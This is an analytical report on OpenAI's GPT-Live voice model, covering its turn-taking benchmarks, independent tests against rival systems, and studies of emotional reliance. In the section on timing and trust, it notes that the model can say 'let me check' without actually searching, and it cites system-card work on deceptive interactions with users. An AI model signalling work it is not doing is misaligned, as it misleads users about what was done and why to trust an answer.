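OpenAI has not explained how GPT-Live separates one voice from another. Uberti and Malkani describe how a server sorts overlapping speech into messages from the user and the assistant, but not how the system handles a third person's voice. A filter might clean the audio before the model receives it. The model might also have learned to ignore distant voices from noisy training recordings, or it might compare each new voice with the one it has heard so far.

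Under a strict version of that last method, the model would accept only the first voice and ignore the friend who joins in during OpenAI's promotional knitting film. But a model that accepts every voice will sometimes answer strangers. The right choice depends on whether the people nearby want to take part, which the model can't tell from the sound of their voices.

On its help page, OpenAI says it designed Live primarily for one-on-one conversation. Live can handle background noise, but the company has not yet optimized it for several speakers, and it "may respond when people are speaking to one another instead of to ChatGPT". This is more guarded than the launch announcement and OpenAI's September demonstration for developers, which invited people to try the model in a coffee shop and to "briefly talk to someone nearby" before continuing. Both descriptions may be accurate, since a short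 aside is easier to handle than two people talking at length in front of an open microphone.

Another difficulty with group conversations is that people often show whom they are asking by looking at that person. Live doesn't support video, so when someone asks "What do you think?", the model can't see whom the speaker is looking at. It has to rely on names, the topic and what people said before.

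If testing shows that the assistant reacts to coughs, music or nearby conversation, OpenAI suggests that developers add an instruction not to treat them as new requests. Another instruction limits full replies to questions about a chosen topic or remarks addressed directly to the assistant. That would suit an assistant in a meeting, although people may often discuss the topic without wanting it to reply.

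OpenAI's help page suggests using headphones, turning on Voice Isolation on an iPhone, and raising the device volume. Headphones keep the assistant's voice from reaching the microphone, which is especially helpful during live translation, when both voices are active much of the time. Voice Isolation, available from the Control Center during a conversation, is meant to bring out the voice of the person using the phone, so it may also filter out a friend who wants to join in. OpenAI doesn't explain why a higher volume would help. It makes replies easier to hear over noise, but without headphones it also sends more of the assistant's voice back into the microphone.

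Before GPT-Live, OpenAI was already recommending Voice Isolation to reduce unintended interruptions in Advanced Voice Mode, according to Neowin's *OpenAI announces new improvements for ChatGPT Advanced Voice Mode*. The setting processes audio before it reaches either model, so it can help both in a noisy café, but not when the user turns to talk to someone else.

jjtechish asked ChatGPT itself what it could hear. It answered that the microphone stays live throughout a session, that it can hear anyone else in the room and that it might respond to them. It advised ending the session before a private conversation. A chatbot's description of its own workings is weak evidence, but here it agrees with the help page. For a shorter exchange with someone else, a user of the phone app can mute the microphone and unmute it afterward, which spares the model from having to judge whom she is talking to.

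## July to November 2026: tests against earlier voice modes

At launch, OpenAI supported its claim of better conversation with a human evaluation comparing GPT-Live and Advanced Voice Mode in matched conversations of 5 to 10 minutes. Raters preferred GPT-Live-1 in 75.7% of cases and GPT-Live-1 mini in 69.2%, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT can now listen and talk at the same time*. The evaluation covered overall preference, turn-taking, interruptions, conversational flow and naturalness.

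This is the most direct evidence on whether ChatGPT's voice conversations improved, because it compares GPT-Live with the mode it replaced. The conversations also lasted several minutes, which gave both systems time to make mistakes. But in its announcement, OpenAI doesn't say how many raters there were, how it recruited them, which languages they spoke or exactly what it matched.

The reliability of the percentages depends partly on the number of raters. With 100 independent comparisons, the margin of error on 75.7% would be about 8 percentage points either way, so GPT-Live-1's lead over the mini version could easily be chance. With 1,000, the margin of error would be under 3 points. The results also depend on who was recruited, since fluent speakers who rarely pause would hardly notice the fault that made Advanced Voice Mode frustrating for language learners and some people with ADHD.

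Some raters may also have preferred GPT-Live for its sound or its answers, since it came with remastered voices and could pass hard questions to GPT-5.5. OpenAI couldn't easily have hidden which system was which, because only one of them says "mhmm" while the user talks. Bastani and Modarressi (2026) note in *People Making Conversation* that the release reports human preference but doesn't show which turn-taking decisions the model gets right.

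### How Full-Duplex-Bench computes a score

Full-Duplex-Bench, a family of public tests, measures those decisions one type at a time. It began with *Full-Duplex-Bench* (Lin and colleagues, 2025). The software plays recordings of a user to a voice model, records the model's output and uses speech recognition to find when each word began. The main measure is the takeover rate, the share of recordings in which the model takes the turn. *An LLM Is All You Need* (2026) gives the number of recordings in each test.

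| Test in the first version | Recordings | Best takeover rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The user pauses in mid-turn | 353 | Low |
| The user talks at length, leaving room for acknowledgments | 55 | Low |
| The user finishes a turn | 119 | High |
| The user interrupts the model | 200 | High |

A user might say "Book a table for", pause, and then add "six people". If the model replies "For how many people would you like the table?" during the pause, that counts as a takeover, but a brief "mhm" does not. A model that took over in 71 of the 353 pause recordings would have a takeover rate of 20%.

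A model that never spoke would get a perfect 0% on pauses but also 0% on finished turns, where the ideal is 100%, so the two results need to be read together. The benchmark also measures how often the model makes acknowledgments and compares their timing with that of human listeners. For interruptions, GPT-4o rates the relevance of the model's answer from 0 to 5.

Version 1.5 covers speech that overlaps with the model's own. GPT-4o reads a transcript of what the model said after the overlap and decides whether it responded to the overlapping words, resumed its earlier reply, expressed confusion or did something else. The software also computes two times:

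*stop latency* = time the model stops − time the user starts

*response latency* = time the model speaks again − time the user ends

Suppose the user at the radiator says "yeah" from 5.0 to 5.3 seconds, and the model stops at 5.21 and speaks again at 6.62. The stop latency is 0.21 seconds and the response latency is 1.32, and the model is silent for 1.4 seconds because of one "yeah". GPT-4o Realtime, a developer model from December 2024 that is closely related to Advanced Voice Mode, averaged these latencies after an acknowledgment. The next table gives the rest of its results, as Lin and colleagues reported them.

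| What overlaps with the model's speech | Recordings | Desired behavior | How often GPT-4o Realtime did this |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An interruption | 200 | Respond | 78% |
| An acknowledgment | 99 | Resume | 70% |
| A remark to someone else | 100 | Resume | 2% |
| Speech in the background | 100 | Resume | 4% |

GPT-4o Realtime answered 91% of the remarks addressed to other people and 93% of the background speech. It was the fastest of the five systems to stop for a real interruption, but it stopped about as fast for everything else. A full-duplex model should have its clearest advantage in telling these cases apart.

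The benchmark has limits that apply to every score below. *A Survey of Full-Duplex Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2026) describes the first version as single-turn, mostly English and static. A static recording can't react, so if the model starts talking halfway through the pause, the recorded user still says "six people" on schedule, whereas a person might stop and start again. Dong, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *DuplexAct*, object that such tests mostly check whether a behavior occurs, not whether it succeeds. A model could get full marks for waiting through the pause even if it then booked a table for two instead of six.

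### The gain of 30 points

On 10 September 2026, when GPT-Live-1 became available to developers, OpenAI announced that the model scored 30 percentage points higher on Full-Duplex-Bench than GPT-Realtime-2.1. OpenAI said the improvement included large gains in turn-taking latency and interactive behavior.

GPT-Realtime-2.1 is a turn-based model for developers, whereas Advanced Voice Mode was still using GPT-4o in late 2025. The 30-point gain is therefore between two products for developers and doesn't measure the change that ChatGPT users heard in July. The gain over the older GPT-4o might well have been larger, but OpenAI published no score for that comparison.

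One overall figure also doesn't show where the gain came from. An average gain of 30 points over four tests could mean 30 on each, or 60 on two and none on the others. Pauses and finished turns probably contributed little, since they left less room for improvement than overlapping speech and acknowledgments. *NemotronLabs VoiceChat* (2026), a paper on a rival model from Nvidia, reproduces public results for an earlier GPT-Realtime. That model took over in 1% of the pauses in one set and 12% in another, and it responded to every finished turn.

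The evaluation firm Artificial Analysis tests similar skills with Conversational Dynamics, a weighted average of scores for turn-taking, pauses, interruptions and brief interjections. GPT-Realtime-2, the direct predecessor of OpenAI's baseline, scored 96.1% at minimal reasoning effort, according to *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders*, so no successor could have gained 30 points on this test. The apparent size of GPT-Live's advantage therefore depends heavily on which situations a test includes and how it weights them.

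### Speak's 80% fewer interruptions

According to the same announcement, the language-tutoring company Speak found in early evaluations that GPT-Live-1 gave learners more time to think and cut interruptions by almost 80% compared with "previous turn-based systems".

An 80% reduction could mean going from ten interruptions per lesson to two, or from one every two lessons to one every ten. OpenAI doesn't give the rate before or after the reduction. It also doesn't say how many learners took part, which languages they were studying, or how Speak decided what counted as an interruption.

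The most important gap is the lack of detail about Speak's earlier systems. If they used a short silence threshold, a longer one might have achieved much of the same reduction, but with slower replies. To show that GPT-Live judges pauses better, the comparison would also need to include how long learners waited for a reply after they had finished speaking.

### Why τ³-Voice says little about turn-taking

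OpenAI's launch charts also included τ³-Voice Telecom, a test in which a voice agent has to solve a simulated customer's telephone or internet problem. *Conversation Is a Two-Body Problem* (2026) explains that in τ-Voice, a closely related benchmark, the customer is a text model that reads a transcript of what the agent says and answers through a synthetic voice. For the launch, OpenAI used an internal variant with a simulated customer it had customized. The Decoder read these approximate results from the chart.

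| System | Tasks solved | Time taken |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Advanced Voice Mode | 30% | 385 seconds |
| GPT-Live-1, Instant | 37% | 225 seconds |
| GPT-Live-1, High | 65% | 385 seconds |

The last two rows use the same voice model, but GPT-Live consults GPT-5.5 Instant in the background in one and GPT-5.5 Thinking at high effort in the other. Switching from Instant to Thinking added 28 points, compared with the 7 points gained between Advanced Voice Mode and GPT-Live-1 on Instant. That 7-point gain may come more from GPT-5.5 Instant than from better timing. The shorter calls on Instant could reflect smoother conversation, quicker answers from the background model, or both.

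In September OpenAI reported first place on the wider test, which it called Tau3, with GPT-6 Astra as the background model at medium effort. The main score is the share of airline, retail and telecom tasks solved on the first attempt, with the three areas weighted equally. A separate part has 97 banking tasks. Turn-taking affects the score only when it affects the outcome, for instance if the agent cuts the customer off while she is giving an account number. An agent that talks over the customer but then makes the right change to her account gets full credit.

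A later version of Full-Duplex-Bench comes closer to combining the two. Its spoken requests contain pauses, hesitations and self-corrections, so an agent that replies too early may act on half a request. OpenAI also reported results on this version, using a cheaper background model, Terra, at low effort. The scores still depend on whether the agent calls the right tools and gives the right answer.

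### The silent test on live traffic

Before launch, OpenAI also ran GPT-Live on a small and growing share of real users' live ChatGPT voice sessions, according to Uberti and Malkani. Advanced Voice Mode answered the user as usual, while GPT-Live received the same audio in read-only mode, so users never heard it.

The tests exposed the new system to real phones, networks and session lengths. A supporting component reached its limit earlier than load tests had predicted, and requests piled up behind it. Sessions that OpenAI routed to distant servers were delayed at several points. Long sessions strained memory, reconnections tested the procedure for restoring a conversation, and ordinary disconnections revealed errors in the shutdown sequence. The engineers began measuring capacity by how many simultaneous sessions the system could sustain with every frame on time, instead of how many requests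 a processor could handle.

These tests could not show whether GPT-Live was good to talk to. Suppose a user says "Book a table for" and pauses. Advanced Voice Mode asks "For how many people?", and she answers "Six". GPT-Live might have waited and let her finish the sentence, but the audio it received from then on was her conversation with Advanced Voice Mode. Users also never heard GPT-Live's acknowledgments, so they could not find them helpful or irritating. At most, OpenAI could have examined GPT-Live's decisions up to the first point where the two systems diverged, but Uberti and Malkani mention no such analysis.

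### Outside tests: acknowledgments and interruptions

There are few independent tests of GPT-Live. Three papers from September and November 2026 tested GPT-Live-1 through OpenAI's API. None included GPT-Live-1.1, the ChatGPT app or Advanced Voice Mode, so their closest comparison with an earlier OpenAI system is again with GPT-Realtime-2.1.

*InteractionBench* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested both models. It streamed the same synthetic English speech to seven voice systems and measured the timing of their replies at the listener's end. Each row below covers 20 to 30 recordings per system.

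| What the system should do | GPT-Live-1 | GPT-Realtime-2.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Acknowledge the user during a long turn without taking over | 60% | 10% |
| Stay silent through a pause of 1.5 seconds | 77% | 87% |
| Start replying soon after the user finishes | 97% | 93% |
| Continue its answer despite an "ok" or "mhm" | 97% | 50% |
| Be talking when the user interrupts, then address the new request | 93% | 90% |

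The two models differed clearly only in how they gave and handled acknowledgments. GPT-Live gave more of them, and the user's "mhm" derailed only one of its answers, compared with half of GPT-Realtime-2.1's. The differences in the other three rows could be due to chance because there were so few recordings. Across all five rows, GPT-Live passed 86% of its runs and GPT-Realtime-2.1 passed 70%. This 16-point lead is roughly half the one OpenAI reported on its own selection of tests.

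The comparison wasn't perfectly even, because GPT-Realtime-2.1 was interrupted earlier in its replies and the two models were played somewhat different acknowledgments. A separate test required systems to stay quiet while a user thought aloud and to answer once she asked. GPT-Live passed 7 of 10 runs and GPT-Realtime-2.1 passed 8, so the test gave no evidence that GPT-Live is better at staying silent.

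Acknowledgments also mattered in a test of Spanish phone calls. *Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation* (Popoca Moran, de Avila-Armenta and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-Live with two cascaded systems, built with the software frameworks Pipecat and LiveKit. The researchers work at or with Freight Technologies, a company that uses AI agents to negotiate trucking rates. A program played a trucker's recorded lines. In one scenario, while the agent was speaking, the program played a question, an acknowledgment such as "ajá", or, as a control, nothing.

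GPT-Live stopped for 25 of 26 interruptions, after a median of 1.2 seconds, which is slow when a user shouts "Wait". The Pipecat system took only 0.3 seconds. GPT-Live also fell silent at 20 of 29 acknowledgments, but it tends to pause for about a second in the middle of its replies, and it fell silent at 13 of 29 control moments, when nobody spoke to it. The acknowledgments may have made it stop more often, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

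GPT-Live was more distinctive in what it did after stopping. It continued the sentence where it had left off after 10 of 19 such stops, and treated the acknowledgment as an answer only once. The Pipecat system treated acknowledgments as answers after 10 of 26 stops. In 3 of 15 Pipecat calls and 2 of 15 LiveKit calls, an "ok" spoken over the agent led it to register a deal the trucker had not accepted. This never happened with GPT-Live. Fifteen calls per system are too few for a reliable rate, but OpenAI warns developers about the same mistake with the word "yes".

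### A late reply can look like patience

The pause results in *InteractionBench* are harder to interpret than the others. *InteractionBench* set GPT-Realtime-2.1's silence threshold to 0.5 seconds and made every pause 1.5 seconds long, so the detector should have ended the turn in all 30 recordings. The model still passed 26. Its replies normally took about 1.5 seconds to reach the listener, so most of them probably either came after the pause or were cancelled when the user started speaking again.

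GPT-Live's 23 passes have the same weakness, but the researchers could check them because OpenAI's server reports the position of GPT-Live's speech on its own clock. The audio reached the researchers about 1.5 seconds later. After they removed that delay, they found that GPT-Live had begun to speak in 28 of the 30 pauses. In 21 of the 30 turn-taking recordings, it had started answering 0.1 to 0.5 seconds before the user finished. The correction lowered its overall timing score from 86% to 56%.

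Such a start can pass if, for example, the pause after "Book a table for" is stretched to 1.5 seconds, so that it runs from 1.0 to 2.5 seconds. If the model starts speaking at 1.2 seconds on its own clock, the user hears it at 2.7, just after she has begun to say "six people". She hears an interruption, but the recording passes the check for model words that begin inside the pause, because none did.

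However, the lower score may be too harsh on GPT-Live. The test counted any sound in a pause as a failure, even an "mhm". The test's instructions also told the model to correct the user's grammar on request, and in some pauses it made corrections nobody had asked for, such as "You don't need a comma". ChatGPT gives GPT-Live different instructions, and reviewers of the app mostly found it patient. Still, 28 out of 30 is hard to reconcile with a model that reliably recognizes an unfinished sentence.

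Popoca Moran and colleagues found a similar delay and divided it into parts. In their calls, the trucker waited a median of 2.44 seconds for GPT-Live's substantive reply. According to GPT-Live's timestamps, the model took 0.80 seconds, almost exactly the 0.798 seconds that OpenAI published as its turn-taking latency. The network and OpenAI's service added about 1.37 seconds, and the rest of the delay occurred between the researchers' computer and the listener. OpenAI's figure therefore seems to measure the model's reaction time, which was about a third of the wait.

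The network accounts for little of the delay, since a round trip to OpenAI's entry server took about 42 milliseconds. Connecting through WebRTC, as ChatGPT does in the browser, didn't shorten the delay. ChatGPT might use faster servers than the API, but no outside test has measured the app.

The evidence that GPT-Live answered faster than the chains of three models was weak, although a full-duplex model should be faster. The median wait was 2.62 seconds with Pipecat and 3.09 with LiveKit, and the researchers could not distinguish GPT-Live's lead over Pipecat from zero. Pipecat had the advantage of running on the same computer as the test program. GPT-Live did make its first sound about half a second before Pipecat, because it often opened with "mm" or "let me check", so the trucker knew sooner that the agent had heard him.

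### Rival models on the same tests

*IndicFDB* (Roy, Banga and colleagues, 2026) has the broadest comparison with competitors. It extends Full-Duplex-Bench to ten languages spoken in India. Most of its clips come from real two-person conversations, and it counts model speech longer than two seconds as a takeover. These are the results for Indian English, with the human listener from the original recordings for comparison.

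| Listener | Waits through pauses | Average reply delay | Avoids takeovers in long turns | Acknowledgments per minute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human | 100% | 0.27 s | 100% | 4.2 |
| GPT-Live-1 | 64% | 0.28 s | 43% | 4.6 |
| Gemini 3.8 Live | 100% | 1.34 s | 99% | 0.5 |
| Grok Voice Think Fast 2.0 | 99% | 2.46 s | 99% | 0.1 |
| PersonaPlex | 90% | 0.36 s | 63% | 5.5 |
| Moshi | 57% | 1.48 s | 3% | 3.4 |

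GPT-Live replied about as fast as a person and acknowledged the speaker about as often, but it took over in more than a third of the clips with pauses. Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok hardly ever took over, but they answered much later and almost never said "mhm". Roy and colleagues conclude that the commercial systems are either fast or robust to pauses, but not both. Nvidia's open model, PersonaPlex, came closest to combining the two in English.

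Nvidia employs several of the researchers, including Roy, who also led the work on PersonaPlex. That is a reason to want the result repeated, though *InteractionBench* also found that GPT-Live starts speaking too early. Roy and colleagues' average reply delay of 0.28 seconds can't include the delay of well over a second that the other two groups measured, so it must reflect a different timeline. GPT-Live's API leaves out silent stretches of audio, and He and colleagues had to reconstruct where its speech belonged. If a recording closed those gaps, the model's speech would appear too early and its handling of pauses would look worse. Roy and colleagues don't mention correcting for this.

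Results also varied by language. GPT-Live waited through 74% of the pause clips in Tamil and 24% in Bengali, but the clips differed between languages, so the speakers may account for part of the gap. In the interruption test, which used the same sentences in every language, the relevance of GPT-Live's answers fell from 4.98 out of 5 in English to 4.00 in Gujarati, while Gemini 3.8 Live stayed at 4.95. This fits OpenAI's warning at launch that the model was less fluent in some languages.

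Gemini's perfect score on pauses may again be partly due to its slowness. Bastani and Modarressi played real pauses from unscripted conversations to several other systems, including an older GPT-Realtime, an earlier Gemini and Grok. Using detectors that relied on silence, these three stayed silent at no more than 2% of the pauses. They usually began talking after the person had resumed, so their delay kept them from speaking during the pause itself. PersonaPlex stayed silent at 22% of the pauses and Moshi at 39%. The human listeners had stayed silent at all of them, though the researchers had deliberately picked pauses that might prompt a system to speak.

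GPT-Live was not in that study. In October, Dong and colleagues tested 14 systems, including GPT-Realtime-2.1, Gemini and Grok, but not GPT-Live. Their benchmark evaluates what a model says after it has waited, stopped or resumed, so it would detect an assistant that waits for the user to finish but then gets the request wrong.

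## Human-like timing and emotional reliance

A voice that acknowledges, waits and yields like a person is easier to talk to, but it may also be easier to believe and to become attached to. At least two outlets raised these concerns when GPT-Live launched. The Deep View's *Why the latest ChatGPT Voice feels more human* warned that people are more likely to believe something that sounds human, and that GPT-Live still makes things up, as other AI models do. The Decoder cited research showing that heavy users of voice models are more prone to emotional dependency, and expected a system that sounds and responds more like a person to increase the risk.

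OpenAI had raised similar concerns in August 2024, when it warned that GPT-4o's audio made people more likely to attribute human qualities to the model, according to The Star's *Can you be emotionally reliant on an AI voice?* (2024). OpenAI thought this might help lonely people but could also reduce their need for human company and harm healthy relationships. Blase Ur, who studies human-computer interaction at the University of Chicago, saw both reasons for OpenAI to be comfortable and reasons for concern in the warning.

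In its *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), OpenAI noted that users could interrupt the model whenever they liked, which would break the norms of human conversation, and that long use might influence those norms. Someone who gets used to a model that always stops when interrupted may become less patient with friends who keep talking.

### Timing and trust

Listeners can learn something about a person's answer from its timing. For example, people often hesitate before stating a fact they are unsure of. GPT-Live produces similar signals, but they may have different causes, and it can answer promptly even when it is wrong. A user who interprets these signals as she would a friend's may trust an answer for a bad reason, such as its speed.

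This is plausible, but The Deep View cites no experiment to support its claim, and the tests of GPT-Live's timing didn't measure whether people believed it more.

Some extra trust would also be justified, because GPT-Live can pass hard questions to a stronger model and so answers them far better than Advanced Voice Mode did. According to The Decoder, GPT-Live-1 scored 84.2% at the high reasoning setting on GPQA, a test of expert-level science questions, compared with 45.3% for Advanced Voice Mode. On BrowseComp, which tests whether a model can find obscure information on the web, the scores were 75.2% and 0.7%. However, GPT-Live-1 mini scored only 31.6% on BrowseComp, and the voice model handles ordinary conversation without the stronger model's help.

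All these answers come in the same voice, so a user can't easily hear which ones deserve more trust. A remark such as "let me check" helps somewhat, but GPT-Live can make it without starting a search. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) examines a related problem in OpenAI's text models, in a section on avoiding deceptive interactions with users that covers coding tasks and a broken search tool. In a voice conversation, a user who isn't looking at the screen is even less likely to notice that no search took place.

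The harm from misplaced trust depends on what people ask. The Deep View also describes an Oxford Internet Institute survey of 2,000 British adults, in which 38% turned to language models for advice on personal relationships and two-thirds for information on health. The survey covered language models in general, so it doesn't measure how many people ask such questions aloud.

### The 2025 studies of ChatGPT's voice mode

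The evidence on attachment is better, though it predates GPT-Live. In March 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab announced two studies in a joint post, *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT*.

In one randomized trial, 981 people used GPT-4o for four weeks and exchanged more than 300,000 messages with it. The researchers asked them to use it for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each participant to text, a neutral and professional voice, or an engaging and expressive voice. They also assigned each one to open-ended, non-personal or personal conversations, which made nine groups of about 109 people. Weekly surveys tracked loneliness, time spent socializing with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

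In *Investigating affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang and colleagues (2025) used software to look for emotional cues in over 4 million ChatGPT conversations and surveyed more than 4,000 users. In both this study and the trial, people with very high usage reported more signs of dependence.

Short voice conversations seemed to make people feel better, while longer daily use often made them feel worse, according to The Decoder's *Advanced voice feature draws heavy ChatGPT users into emotional bonds, study finds*. A small group of users formed much stronger emotional connections with ChatGPT than others did and more often called it a "friend".

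The comparison between the engaging and neutral voices comes closest to testing whether a more human manner is harmful. The joint post by OpenAI and the Media Lab reported that the engaging voice led to no worse outcomes over four weeks than the neutral voice or text did. This counts against the view that a more human voice always creates more dependence, but it doesn't rule out a small effect. Each of the three modes had about 327 participants, so the trial could easily have missed a difference of less than about a fifth of a standard deviation. Four weeks may also be too short for a habit to become a problem.

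The results for heavy use are harder to interpret because participants chose how much to talk. Long conversations might make people lonelier or more dependent, but people who are already lonely might also talk more. MIT Media Lab acknowledges in its version of the joint post, *OpenAI MIT research collaboration affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT*, that the trial can't show whether duration of use or personal characteristics caused the outcomes. People who had a stronger tendency toward attachment in relationships, or who saw the AI as a friend that could fit into their personal life, were more likely to experience negative effects.

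*Chatbot Use Creates Emotional Bonds* reports that using ChatGPT was associated with less loneliness but also with less social contact. The trial had no group that went without ChatGPT, so the researchers couldn't separate the chatbot's effect from, for example, a seasonal change in mood.

Surprisingly, personal conversations were associated with more loneliness but, at moderate levels of use, with less emotional dependence and less problematic use. Non-personal conversations tended to increase dependence, especially among heavy users, so someone who uses voice mode only for recipes and homework may still come to rely on it.

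### What the studies can predict about GPT-Live

Participants who used voice talked to the turn-based Advanced Voice Mode. The engaging and neutral voices differed in manner and expressiveness but took turns in the same way. The trial therefore didn't test the behaviors OpenAI added in July 2026.

Better timing could matter indirectly by making long conversations more comfortable. Frequent interruptions are unpleasant, but they also give users a reason to stop. Quartz (2026) reported that Atty Eleti, the product lead for ChatGPT Voice, said at a press briefing that he had talked to the new version for 30 to 40 minutes at a time on walks. That is six to eight times the trial's daily minimum.

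Whether longer conversations would do harm depends on why heavy users fared worse in 2025. If long use caused the dependence, a voice mode that encourages people to keep talking could create more of it. If loneliness caused both the long use and the dependence, many people could talk for longer without becoming more dependent, though a lonely person might find GPT-Live harder to stop using.

A new trial could separate these possibilities by randomly assigning people to two versions of GPT-Live, one that makes acknowledgments and one instructed not to, and comparing how long their conversations are and how dependent they are after several months. A third group using a turn-based model would show the overall effect of moving from turn-based voice to GPT-Live. If the effect of an "mhmm" is small, as it may well be, the trial would need more people than the one in 2025.

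### Emotional-reliance scores in the July system card

OpenAI tested how GPT-Live responds to users who show signs of emotional reliance and reported the results in its launch system card. Higher scores are better.

| Source of the prompts | Advanced Voice Mode | GPT-Live-1 | Advanced Voice Mode mini | GPT-Live-1 mini |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real use | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Synthetic | 0.72 | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.89 |

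The card doesn't define the score. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, from October 2025, defines the corresponding measure for text models as the share of responses that avoid content disallowed by OpenAI's policies on unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT or attachment to it. Language models grade the responses. If the July scores work the same way, GPT-Live-1 gave an acceptable response to 82% of the prompts from real use.

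Those prompts came from users who had agreed to share their audio, and OpenAI removed personal details. It chose difficult cases, so the scores don't show how often ChatGPT goes wrong in ordinary use. For the synthetic set, OpenAI wrote prompts based on its safety policies and converted them to speech. These prompts targeted rare situations and the boundaries of what the policies allow.

OpenAI expects synthetic prompts and real conversations to give different results at times. A synthetic prompt usually presents a clear risk, and a good score shows that the model has learned to apply the policy to it. Real conversations are often more ambiguous and can have a longer history, and some users keep pushing the model toward an unsafe answer. OpenAI says failures in real conversations can also be subtler and less severe.

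The real conversations are probably the better guide to emotional reliance. Someone who has come to depend on ChatGPT is unlikely to say so in one sentence. After weeks of friendly conversation, she may mention in passing that she no longer calls her sister. A model that would respond well to "I only need you" could easily miss this.

GPT-Live-1's lower score on real prompts was not statistically significant, but that doesn't show that the two models are equally safe. OpenAI doesn't give the number of prompts, but if there were 100 and each model's results were independent, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere between a fall of 16 percentage points and a rise of 4.

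The way OpenAI selected the prompts makes the result slightly more worrying. It built the set around cases where Advanced Voice Mode had not given ideal responses, which should favor a new model. Suppose two models each handle 90% of all prompts well and make their mistakes independently. On a set containing only the first model's failures, the second would still handle about 90% well, so it would look much safer even though the two are equally safe overall. OpenAI's selection can't have been that strict, since Advanced Voice Mode scored 0.88, but it probably still favored GPT-Live-1. Even so, GPT-Live-1 scored lower than Advanced Voice Mode on emotional reliance, and on none of the other five categories. On self-harm, for example, it scored 0.96, up from Advanced Voice Mode's 0.89.

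OpenAI also asked internal and external testers to provoke unsafe behavior in several languages, with the system-level safeguards switched off. Because of early results, it focused on emotional reliance, self-harm and sexual content. It reports that later rounds of testing confirmed its fixes were robust, but gives no figures for those rounds.

All these July scores are for GPT-Live-1 and GPT-Live-1 mini. They can't be assumed to apply to GPT-Live-1.1, the successor released in October, which has a separate system card listed on OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page.

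### Safe words and a sympathetic listener

The July card describes how OpenAI judged the safety of GPT-Live's responses. It reports no separate test of how the model's timing or acknowledgments affect users.

Suppose a user says, "You're the only one who really listens to me. I cancelled dinner with my sister so we could talk." GPT-Live replies, "I'm happy to talk, but I hope you'll call her too." A grader would probably accept that reply. The user might have heard it after a silence, or after GPT-Live said a warm "mhmm" and "yeah" while she was speaking. The reply is the same either way, but the "mhmm" and "yeah" give her more evidence that ChatGPT listens. If the "yeah" came right after her first sentence, she could even take it as agreement.

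The real-use test may have left out timing. OpenAI says it transcribed the audio, generated the model's response and then evaluated it, but doesn't say whether the model received the recording or only the transcript. With only the transcript, GPT-Live couldn't have responded to hesitation or tone of voice. The synthetic test used spoken prompts, but speech generated from text may lack an upset person's pauses and changes of tone.

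### OpenAI's safeguards

In its launch announcement, OpenAI says it gave GPT-Live dedicated safety training in key risk areas and tested areas including emotional reliance. According to Quartz, the company also says it isn't presenting the voice mode as an AI companion. That may influence how people use it, but the 2025 trial suggests that practical conversations can also lead to dependence.

During a conversation, the automated checks can steer or interrupt a reply, play a spoken safety message, display sources of support, or end the call. OpenAI adapted ChatGPT's existing support process for conversations about self-harm, including crisis helplines, to voice. It also trained the model to behave appropriately with teenagers. Parents can block a teenager's access to ChatGPT Voice, and those with linked accounts may receive a notification if there are signs of possible self-harm.

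These checks are better suited to catching a dangerous statement than a gradual change in someone's habits. A user who talks to ChatGPT for 40 minutes every evening instead of seeing friends may never say anything that should trigger one. Ending the call would also be a harsh response to attachment, since it could feel like rejection to the person most likely to be hurt by it.

Gradual changes take longer to observe, and OpenAI said at launch that it was introducing longer-term measurement and monitoring of emotional reliance. In October 2025 it estimated that 0.15% of users in a given week showed potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, according to Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis*. With more than 800 million weekly users at the time, that was about 1.2 million people. This baseline covers text as well as voice, so OpenAI would need separate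 figures for voice users before and after July 2026 to see whether GPT-Live made a difference.

Conversations alone may not be enough to measure emotional reliance. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* lists user research alongside evaluations and data from real conversations as ways to understand such risks. Software that looks for expressions of attachment could miss someone who asks ChatGPT only about work and cooking but feels unable to get through the day without it, so OpenAI would also have to ask people how they feel and how much time they spend with others.

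## October to December 2026: GPT-Live-1.1 and the retirement of the earlier modes

On 15 October 2026 OpenAI began replacing both of its July voice models in ChatGPT. GPT-Live-1.1 took over from GPT-Live-1, and a smaller version, GPT-Live-1.1 Quip, took over from GPT-Live-1 mini. In a short release note, OpenAI promised more natural accents across languages, new voices, and a "wider range of short phrases" to tell users that the model is searching. The note did not mention pauses, interruptions or acknowledgments.

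The timing may have changed anyway. A full-duplex model learns from its training when to speak, so any further training can change how long it waits, even if the developer only meant to improve its accent. The outside tests that found GPT-Live-1 started speaking too early did not include the new models.

By late October, Plus and Pro subscribers had GPT-Live-1.1, while free users had Quip, according to OpenAI's help page. Subscribers to Go, the cheapest paid plan, also had Quip, although they had the larger model at launch. The new voices include Aube and Rivage for French, Himari and Rindō for Japanese, and one more for English, Bubbie.

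An accent includes intonation, which helps listeners judge whether a speaker has finished. If ChatGPT ended a French sentence with English intonation, a French user might wait for more or start speaking too soon. Better accents could therefore help users time their turns, but they wouldn't help the model judge when a user has finished.

### Why "checking" matters

GPT-Live usually says something brief before it passes a question to a background model. GPT-Realtime-2, OpenAI's turn-based model for developers, already used such phrases. Windows Report's *OpenAI Launches GPT-Realtime-2, Real-Time Translation and Whisper Audio APIs* calls them preambles and gives the example "let me check that".

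Suppose a user asks for the last train back on Saturday and the search takes six seconds. If the model says nothing, she can't tell whether it is searching, didn't hear her or is waiting for her to go on. She may ask again, and the answer to her first question may then interrupt her. If the model quickly says "checking", it takes the turn, and she knows it will speak next.

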